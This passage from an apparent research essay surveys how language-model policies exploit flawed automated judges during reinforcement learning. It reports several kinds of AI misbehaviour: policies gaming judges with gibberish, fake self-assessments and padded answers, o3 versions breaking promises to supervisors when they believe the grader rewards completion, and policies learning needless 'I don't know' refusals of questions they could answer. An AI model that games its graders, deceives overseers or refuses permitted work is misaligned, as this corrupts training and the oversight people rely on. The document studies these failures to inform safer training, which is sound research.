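### KL penalties, other tasks and larger models

Much of this evidence comes from training without a KL penalty, but the experiments that used one give little reason to think it would have changed the outcome. Liu and colleagues added a penalty and still saw severe overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

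Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is hard where judges are most needed, because without true answers nobody can see when the policy's answers are at their best. The harm from missing that point varies a great deal. In the 7B to 32B comparison, choosing the final version of the policy instead of the best one lowered the reference panel's score by only 0.45% to 1.81%. The judge's errors inflated its scores in that comparison but did little harm to the answers.

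Most of these experiments use school mathematics because it comes with answer keys, but policies also exploit judges in other subjects. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), policies trained on medical and science rubrics learned to satisfy the training judge, but their answers were no better when graded by a stronger judge.

Most of the policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and even the Gemini policy belonged to Google's lighter, cheaper line of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident in production that provides some of the best evidence for the largest models. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin"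 above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

This was one reward among several, and OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs in later training, so the case does not isolate the effect of a frozen judge. But it suggests that a slight, consistent bias in a reward can become a noticeable habit in a frontier model. The habit was hard to catch because one mention of a goblin is harmless and no test score dropped. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

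## Which errors a policy finds and which it spreads

The harm from training a policy against a judge depends on which outputs the judge scores wrongly and whether the policy produces them often enough for training to reinforce them. The judge's error rate explains little of the harm.

### Fewer errors, worse results

Egashira and colleagues compared two faulty checkers on arithmetic problems. The first accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. The second accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, so it made fewer mistakes. Policies trained against the second checker still ended up worse, probably because one-sided errors kept pushing their answers in the same direction.

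Gupta and Joshi also built checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was a polite opener, the policy added it and then mostly solved the problem properly, reaching a final accuracy of 64%. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy began to write imitation programs with invented results, and its final accuracy was 0.6%. Under a correct checker, it was 86%. Both flawed checkers had the same flaw, but only the programming language's name was associated with a bad way of doing arithmetic.

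*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch on a task where a program can compute true quality exactly. The policy had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by citing the facts that determined the decision. One faulty verifier checked only whether the policy stated the right decision, so it picked the better of two explanations no more often than chance. Another checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but ignored irrelevant ones, and it picked wrongly only 21% of the time.

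The second verifier did more damage than the first. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough, and true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. This verifier lowered quality in all ten repetitions compared with training on the exact reward, though the size of the drop varied considerably. Under the first verifier, quality fell only to 0.71, because nearly every answer received full marks and training had almost nothing to reinforce. A language model judge whose errors left the ranking of explanations intact did no harm.

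### Flaws that one policy missed

Researchers had designed most of these errors, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied unplanned flaws in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. In their experiments, fixed rules compared the policy's answers to mathematics problems with an answer key, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reviewed the answers that the rules rejected. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of this model to do the reviewing. On a fixed test, the copy recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, compared with 49% for the original model, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

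The fine-tuned model was the better verifier, but training a policy against it gave worse results. After about 450 steps, the policy began to submit single symbols or long strings of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The reward surged while scores from GPT-4o, used as the gold standard, kept falling. The policy trained against the original model did not do this, and it reached a higher peak on mathematics benchmarks, 57.3 compared with 55.6.

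But the original model had many flaws too. Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and unsupported assertions that the answer was right. The original model accepted gibberish 21% of the time, about twice as often as the fine-tuned copy did. They suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original model's flaws. Testing the judge alone could not have shown which flaws the policy would find.

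### Exposure

How often training rewards a judge's error also depends on how often the policy produces that kind of bad answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's exposure as the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern, multiplied by the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of times the pattern is rewarded in that step.

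One of their policies wrote 256 answers per step. At the start, 1.40% of its answers asserted that they were correct without working anything out, and the judge accepted 90% of such assertions. Another 1.87% imitated a system message, and the judge accepted 30% of those. The expected numbers of rewards per step were therefore

256 × 0.0140 × 0.90 = 3.2 for the assertions, and

256 × 0.0187 × 0.30 = 1.4 for the imitation messages.

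The imitation messages were more common, but the assertions earned more than twice as many rewards. The policy exploited the assertions first, at about step 60.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns because their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, otherwise produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with worthless ones. Each of 14 patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these amounts across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then trained against seven judges for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

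Policies exploited their judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's acceptance rate multiplied by its frequency. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and was the most common in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

The acceptance rate alone predicts which patterns a policy will exploit almost as well as exposure does. Given one pattern that a policy exploited and one that it did not, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the acceptance rate did so 94% of the time. Knowing how often the policy produces a pattern mainly helps to predict which of several acceptable patterns it will exploit first, and when. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation, from about 138 steps at two rewards per step to about 68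 at four. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure identified the right pattern and a correct range of steps every time.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. This fits the idealized calculation, in which a higher average score eventually outweighs a low starting frequency. Removing a flaw may also achieve little if others remain. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

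### What the seeding leaves open

Three control runs against the most vulnerable judge, without planted patterns, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In the seeded main runs, worthless answers had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would let through by accident. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which exploit comes first when a policy already produces several, but weak evidence about how often an ordinary small policy would begin to exploit its judge.

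Other policies have found flaws without such help. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained did so with nothing planted, though it was larger and trained for longer. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the policy began submitting empty answers that the judge accepted.

Some exploits are also common from the start, as in Wang's experiments. By the same arithmetic, Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge would at first have rewarded about 54 wrong answers in every 256 from the smaller policy. Those answers did not form a single pattern, so this figure is only loosely comparable to those of Lyu and colleagues.

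### Hard problems and accurate verifiers

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They saw none on easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with an exposure of up to nine rewards per step.

GRPO compares answers within a group, which probably explains much of this. An accepted answer gets +1.73 if the judge accepts two out of eight, as in the earlier example, but only +0.58 if it accepts six. On a hard problem, an exploit may be one of the few accepted answers, whereas on an easy one it is grouped with correct answers that the judge accepts almost every time. In these runs, an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

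Lyu and colleagues also retested the two verifiers that Huang and colleagues had compared, this time starting training from identical policies. The fine-tuned verifier graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy and the original with 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the worthless patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Such answers were too rare in an ordinary test to affect the measured accuracy much, as Wahi's argument would suggest.

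### When a judge rejects correct answers

False acceptances get most of the attention. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), for example, describes them as more directly connected to reward hacking than false rejections. A policy gains nothing from a correct answer that the judge rejects, and it can often find another way to earn the reward. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. A Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it otherwise would have.

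Still, false rejections are common, and they weaken the trained policy. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when stronger models wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. In the same line of work, repairing such errors raised a trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

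If the judge rejects correct answers on a whole subject, the policy can't avoid the error by rewording its answers. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that subject then at best leaves the policy unchanged. It can also make the policy considerably worse.

### Eleven rejected answers about capitals

Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs for *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, in which language models answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". The two policies were a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. An answer the judge accepted received a reward of 1, an answer it rejected received 0, and "I don't know" received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

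One judge, at its default setting, accepted so many wrong answers that policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance made it stricter. At the strictest setting, it accepted an answer only if it rated the probability that the answer was correct above about 98%. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer at 96%.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. The Llama policy answered 12 of these correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12. Yue and Vance then asked the trained policy about former states that had not come up in training. Before training, it had correctly named the capitals of 187 of these states. Now it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still named nearly all the present-day capitals it had named before. When Yue and Vance blocked the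 words "I don't know", the policy gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had retained most of those answers.

To test whether so few verdicts could be responsible, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from a judge, and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. With a lenient list, the policy refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. With a strict list, it refused 31% and 97%. Rejecting just 4 of the 12 under the strict list produced 85% refusal.

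### Single answers and kinds of question

The grader's errors on individual answers mostly did not affect how the policy answered other questions. In one test, the grader accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers, chosen arbitrarily so that they had nothing in common. By the end of training, it accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorized which ones earned a reward. On new questions, it accepted 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

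Yue and Vance measured how much of an error's effect on the training questions also appeared on new ones:

| Error in the grader | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects correct answers, as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

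An error spreads if the policy can recognize, in a new question or in its own answer, what the misjudged cases had in common. For example, the policy can recognize that a new question is about a former state, whereas memorizing a wrong answer about one singer doesn't help it with a question about another. A grader's knowledge of individual facts spreads as poorly as its individual mistakes. Training with an answer key, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

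The policy can also turn a judge's tendency into something close to a rule. One strict judge rejected 84% of the Llama policy's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained against it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The reward probably explains this. If the policy treats each kind of question as a whole, it earns more by answering only the kinds where the judge accepts more than half of its answers, and refusing the rest.

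### Why average accuracy hid the loss

The ordinary test of 750 new questions included only 11 former-state capitals that the Llama policy had known, so refusing all of them would lower its accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points. Under the lenient list, the policies refused 6% to 8% of the test questions regardless of the 12 verdicts, even though one version had learned to refuse nearly all of its former-state capitals.

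The strictest judges made policies refuse many questions whose answers they knew, but no more than strictness alone would. Across three sets of questions, policies trained against these judges refused 25.5 such questions per 100 new ones. Policies trained with random rejections, which refused equally often overall, refused 26.6. These averages don't show that the judges had changed which questions the policies refused. Yue and Vance broke down the refusals on 2,569 fresh questions and found a second loss, on questions asking which country a place is in. The Llama policies refused 83% of those they had confidently known, compared with 42% after random rejections. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss on former-state capitals.

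### A general rule without a motive

These refusals show that errors that lower scores can also fill a policy's output with bad answers, if a bad answer is the next best way to earn a reward. This qualifies the claim about such errors in the argument against relying on a goalless judge. The judge underrated a correct answer, so an unnecessary "I don't know" outscored it. The argument's third premise, that some bad outputs score higher than good ones, therefore holds even when the judge never overrates anything.

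The policy did not need to search for loopholes, and neither model needed a motive, for a few rejections to become a general rule. The policy was instructed to say "I don't know" when it did not know, and the reward for doing so was not hidden. A 96% estimate for Rome was reasonable, but the researchers had chosen a cut-off that turned it into a rejection.

The evidence comes from short factual questions and small models, and the size of the effect varied. Under four strict judges, the Llama policies refused to name 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals they had known, and the Qwen policies 53% to 82%. Yue and Vance also looked for this problem in open-ended requests. The judges' mistaken rejections there did not cluster by subject, so the researchers could not test whether such a cluster would spread.

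Their clearest case of harm without a motive came from an answer key, not a judge model. On one set of questions, the key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because they did not match its wording. Both the rejections and the refusals that followed were spread over every kind of question. The Llama policy ended up refusing 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs the Qwen policy answered "I don't know" to all of them.

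## The objection that a trained policy need not aim at the judge's score

A policy can be trained against a judge without knowing about the judge or trying to get a high score from it, though the phrase "optimizes against" suggests that it does both. The learning algorithm does the optimizing, and the policy it produces may not represent the judge at all. If only policies that try to fool their judges were dangerous, a critic could fairly ask how often ordinary training produces one.

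### Shaped by a score or aiming at it

In reinforcement learning, the policy usually doesn't see its scores, which only determine how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages each answer. This can give the policy a habit without any interest in scores. In one experiment, a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

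Suppose a judge overrates medical answers that cite journal articles. One policy cites articles because training reinforced answers that did so. Another has worked out that the judge rewards citations and adds them to raise its score. Their answers may be identical, but if both came to believe that the judge now marks citations down, only the second would stop citing articles.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to define reward-seeking. A model seeks reward to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader here is any automated process that scores a model's outputs, such as a judge model or a set of software tests.

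Outputs alone rarely show which kind of policy produced them. The policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment may have added fake assessments of its answers to mislead the judge, or it may have first produced them by chance and repeated them because they earned rewards.

### Turner's argument against grader-optimization

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that developers should not try to build agents whose goal is a high rating. He considered a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. In his example, the developer wants diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and training is meant to make the actor aim for high ratings.

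Suppose the training succeeds completely, so that the actor aims for high ratings and pursues diamonds only as a means of getting them. If the grader predicts a million diamonds from an honest plan for a factory and a billion from a plan whose wording makes it overestimate, the actor will choose the second plan. Turner called this grader-optimization. Such an agent searches for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader was meant to reward.

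Turner expected the same trouble with goals as simple as planting flowers, so he did not attribute it to the difficulty of defining diamonds. The trouble can also arise without the agent tampering with any equipment. If the grading rule were how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, the agent would look for plans that would fool him.

In an essay with Garrett Baker, Turner compared two imaginary children, one who wants to work hard and one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he spends less time on his schoolwork. If he became far more intelligent, he might find a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that would make her rate his plan at 10 million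 instead of the usual 8 or 9.

Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident of this even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

His argument is about what the trained agent aims at. He explicitly excluded from it the practice of using scores as rewards during training, which is how developers normally use a judge. He also excluded a person who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun, because that person isn't looking for whatever would produce the strongest possible feeling of fun. His argument therefore applies to a policy trained against a judge only if the policy comes to aim at the judge's score.

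### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner argued in another 2022 essay that reinforcement learning would not generally produce agents that aim mainly at reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have a reason not to press it. Pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, and a robot that spent its time pressing the button would collect less rubbish.

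Selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet humans mostly want other things. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

Turner restricted his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the environment. GRPO is such a method. He accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches over all possible plans, would pursue its reward. A forum question, *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

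Turner had assumed that an agent would form other goals before it knew what reward was. But a language model has read about rewards, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already produce thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner later acknowledged this and said he considered reward-driven agents more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce them spontaneously.

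*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues that critics confuse two behaviours. A model that writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it values the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, the paper cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

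Being trained on a judge's score is different from aiming at it, but this distinction does little to help a developer whose judge is faulty. A program with the test results written into it is an exploit whether or not the policy that wrote it aims at the score.

### Whether good values need a perfect grader

Turner also drew the more hopeful conclusion that if training can make an agent care about diamonds themselves, nobody has to build a grader that rates every possible plan correctly. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* calls such robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

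Turner describes values as influences on decisions that can be imperfect without failing. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet when hungry or salivating at the word "candy", and removing one does not stop the person liking sweets. An agent that cares about diamonds and can think about its own thinking will try to avoid fooling itself, because a plan that only seems to produce diamonds leaves it with fewer diamonds. He suggested starting from a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. The rewards would have to be right often enough to form the value, but they would not have to withstand a search for their worst errors.

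Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that wrong rewards can give an agent wrong values. If the developer rewards a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, the agent may come to value the pictures. Or the rewards may strengthen the thought that a plan will make pretty, transparent rocks, and the agent may later fill the universe with clear quartz. The agent doesn't try to fool anyone in either case, but the developer still doesn't get diamonds.

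Turner answered that an agent with roughly the right values will do roughly the right thing, whereas an agent that searches for the highest rating can fail because of a single badly overrated plan. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect but said the same of graders, which only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit their errors. He thought it unclear which design was safer. Another commenter argued that the grader-based design was worse because training could instil the wrong aim, and even an agent with the intended aim would try to fool the grader. Shah thought that the size of the errors mattered more than the number of places where they could occur.

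Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change, cannot penalize a plan for being "sketchy", and are applied to a vast number of possible plans. A grader that averaged a billion remembered patterns could lose a few of them and still work. Byrnes also thought that Turner's contrast depended on point of view. If an agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent may believe it has found a clever way to make diamonds, while the programmer sees it exploiting a mistake. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that he meant agents that mainly or only optimize the grader's output.

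A frozen judge that supplies the whole reward is close to the kind of grader Byrnes described, because it never changes and has to score whatever the policy produces. His reply therefore supports updating judges and basing their scores partly on how the policy reached its answer, but it does not justify leaving a judge frozen.

Agents with good values can also make bad mistakes. One correspondent imagined the hard-working child reading popular neuroscience, concluding that surgery would cure his distractions, and asking a friend to operate. Turner accepted that this could happen, but claimed that such mistakes should be rarer because the child is not looking for them and would rather avoid them.

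Turner argues persuasively that an agent searching for its grader's errors is more dangerous than one that occasionally runs into them. But Shah's objection matters more for judges. The judge's errors shape the policy whether it learns to aim for high scores or for the wrong thing. Even Turner's method needs someone to decide when to give the reward, and if a judge model decides, its mistakes affect what the policy learns.

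### Evidence that models reason about their graders

Much of this debate took place before researchers could examine the written reasoning of models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI studied part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, the reasoning might consider whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

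Metagaming became more common over the course of training, in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also increased where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. After later alignment training, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test where the model could falsify logs, though the researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down. On an impossible coding task, the share fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In ordinary use, metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies the researchers sampled.

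A model can think about its grader without trying to please it, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although using it was the way to complete the task.

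| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly when its preference conflicted with that of users or leadership. Training made much less difference when users and leadership disagreed.

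Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks where altering the tests earned the reward. For one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims at its score, at least in some settings. They do not refute Turner's prediction, which was about models that would interfere with the reward signal and choose reward over finishing the task. The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from a single training run, tested mainly on short programming tasks. The invented documents described a grader of code, so the results may not carry over fully to a judge of essays or medical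 advice.

Researchers dispute how far such aims explain everyday misbehaviour. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". It argues that many familiar faults, such as overstating how well a task went, are reflexes, because they persist even after the user makes clear that they are unwelcome, whereas a model trying to please its judge would adapt. One of the metagaming researchers objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The author already accepted this, and maintained that the behaviour depends on the context. Both kinds of behaviour probably exist, sometimes in the same model.

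### What an aim adds to selection

The argument against relying on a goalless judge holds even if the policy has only reflexes and doesn't aim at the judge's score. Training can make an exploit more common in a policy that has no concept of a judge, provided that the policy sometimes produces the exploit and the judge rewards it. So Turner is right that a judge used in training doesn't have to score every conceivable output correctly, which matters to developers. The judge's errors do no harm on outputs that the policy never comes near.

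A policy that aims at the score weakens that protection, because it can reason its way to exploits that it would almost never produce by chance. In the earlier example, an exploit with a probability of one in a billion would appear about once in 244,000 rounds of sampling. If the policy instead considers, in 1% of its answers, what the judge might reward, and one in 1,000 of those attempts finds the exploit, the probability rises to one in 100,000 and the exploit appears about once every 24 rounds. Each success can also reinforce the reasoning that led to it, which the policy can then apply to other tasks.

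There is some direct evidence that such reasoning increases reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that suppressing this representation during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

The two kinds of policy also differ after training ends. A policy with only reflexes keeps its habits even where they no longer raise its score, but it does not look for new errors to exploit. A policy that aims at scores can look for errors in a judge it has never trained against, such as a monitor that reviews its actions in use. Switching to a better judge would make this policy's old exploits useless but would not remove its aim, and further training might only teach it what the new judge rewards. Its good behaviour under the judge is also a poor guide to what it will do when it believes that nothing is scoring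 it.

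## What the absence of goals removes from the problem

A policy's aims affect how quickly it finds a judge's errors. If the judge had aims too, developers would face problems that counting its errors might not reveal. The regress objection combines four worries about a judge:

1. It may favour some outcome and choose its verdicts to bring that outcome about.
2. It may grade well while developers are testing it and differently afterwards.
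3. It may collude with the policy and pass bad answers because both of them gain.
4. Its verdicts may fail under pressure, when selection favours whatever it overrates.

A goalless judge doesn't choose its verdicts for their effects, so it raises only the fourth worry.

### What developers no longer have to check

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an extreme form of the first worry. An AI that can affect the world only by answering questions might use its answers to talk people into releasing it. One of the two remedies the paper proposes is to restrict the AI to a short list of answers that are probably safe.

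A judge that can only accept or reject can't persuade anyone with a single verdict, but its verdicts together shape the policy. In 1,000 rounds of training with 4,096 answers each, it would give about four million of them. A judge that preferred a certain kind of policy could choose its verdicts to produce one. A judge without goals has just as much influence but doesn't direct it towards anything.

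The second worry is that a judge might recognize a test and have a reason to pass it, which would make a good result much weaker evidence. If a goalless judge makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen answers, a developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on answers of that kind is below 0.1%. A goalless judge could still have a habit of grading more carefully when a question looks like a benchmark, but random checks of its verdicts in real use would expose the habit because the judge has no motive to hide it.

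Something like collusion can also occur without goals. In the comparison of 21 models described earlier, stronger models accepted more wrong answers from their own model family. But after developers block one signal, a goalless judge won't agree on a new one with the policy, which would have to find another weakness without the judge's help.

### A Predictor with no stake in the outcome

These benefits are large if developers can build a judge that is both capable and goalless. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case that this is possible. The paper describes a model that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. It calls the model disinterested because training gives the model no stake in what its answers bring about.

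Language models learn by imitating text, and much of that text expresses human goals. Bengio and colleagues would instead label each training record as either an established fact or a claim that somebody made. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but it would not record the acceleration itself as a fact. The Predictor would learn to explain why people make such claims instead of making them. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a fixed dataset and some initial assumptions.

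The central rule is that training must never reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A developer who rewarded forecasts for coming true would be rewarding the Predictor for causing the failure. Under the rule, the failure can affect training only as an ordinary record in a later run's dataset. The Predictor may still estimate what would happen if the software released its forecast.

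Accuracy alone would not stop a Predictor from steering what it forecasts. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance of a rise. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 could forecast a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number was below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. These forecasts would steer the number towards 5 and still be perfectly calibrated.

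Their formal condition, consequence-invariance, rules out rewards for this kind of steering. It applies to relabellings of the future that leave the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping up and down in this example. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, so it can't favour one that steers towards 5 over one that steers towards −5. The ideal posterior satisfies a stronger condition, since it gives the same answers after relabelling. Consequence-invariance still allows training to reward some steering, such as steering towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

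Read strictly, the rule also forbids a natural way of choosing a judge. If a developer trains a separate policy against each of five judges and keeps the judge that produced the best policy, the developer has selected that judge for the consequences of its verdicts.

### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

Bengio and colleagues propose using the Predictor as a guardrail against a specified harm. The Predictor estimates the probability of the harm with and without an output, and the surrounding software blocks the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, so software with a threshold of 0.5 would block the output.

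Training might still produce a Predictor that underestimates harm. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded outputs together raise the log-odds of harm above a second threshold over the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are rare, because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together.

In one example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to get 100 harmful messages past the guardrail for each user, or 10,000 in all. Suppose 1% of possible Predictors would pass any given one of these messages, and the errors are independent. The share that would pass all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

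The main theorem doesn't assume independence. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups together possible Predictors with similar training loss, which measures their distance from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. After training, at most C × R of each group is dangerous, so the same limit applies overall. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

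Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect a small C. Training that never rewards a Predictor for its effects does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, although it could favour them by accident.

### What the bound assumes

The proof's conclusion depends almost entirely on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is not small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

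The main reason to doubt that R is so small is that a Predictor's errors can share a cause. Suppose one Predictor in 100 mistakes a certain gentle style of manipulation for kindness. If the chatbot always uses that style, one Predictor in 100 will pass all 10,000 messages, so R could be around 1% instead of 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors follow directions in which Predictors can vary widely without much change in their loss. In the experiments on former-state capitals, the judge's rejections clustered by subject, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

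The bound also measures safety relative to the ideal posterior, not the truth. If the dataset contains too little information about a hazard, even the ideal posterior may miss it. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would be safe enough. They specify requirements for labelling the data and leave the algorithm to later work.

The argument about the Predictor explicitly excludes adversarial queries, harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and surrounding software that combines the Predictor with an untrusted agent. Such a combined system may pursue goals even though the Predictor does not. The argument therefore addresses worries about the Predictor's motives and largely sets aside the pressure from a policy trained against it.

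Somebody must also define the harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their own definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That is reasonable unless a developer trains a policy to get past the guardrail.

### When the policy supplies the coordination

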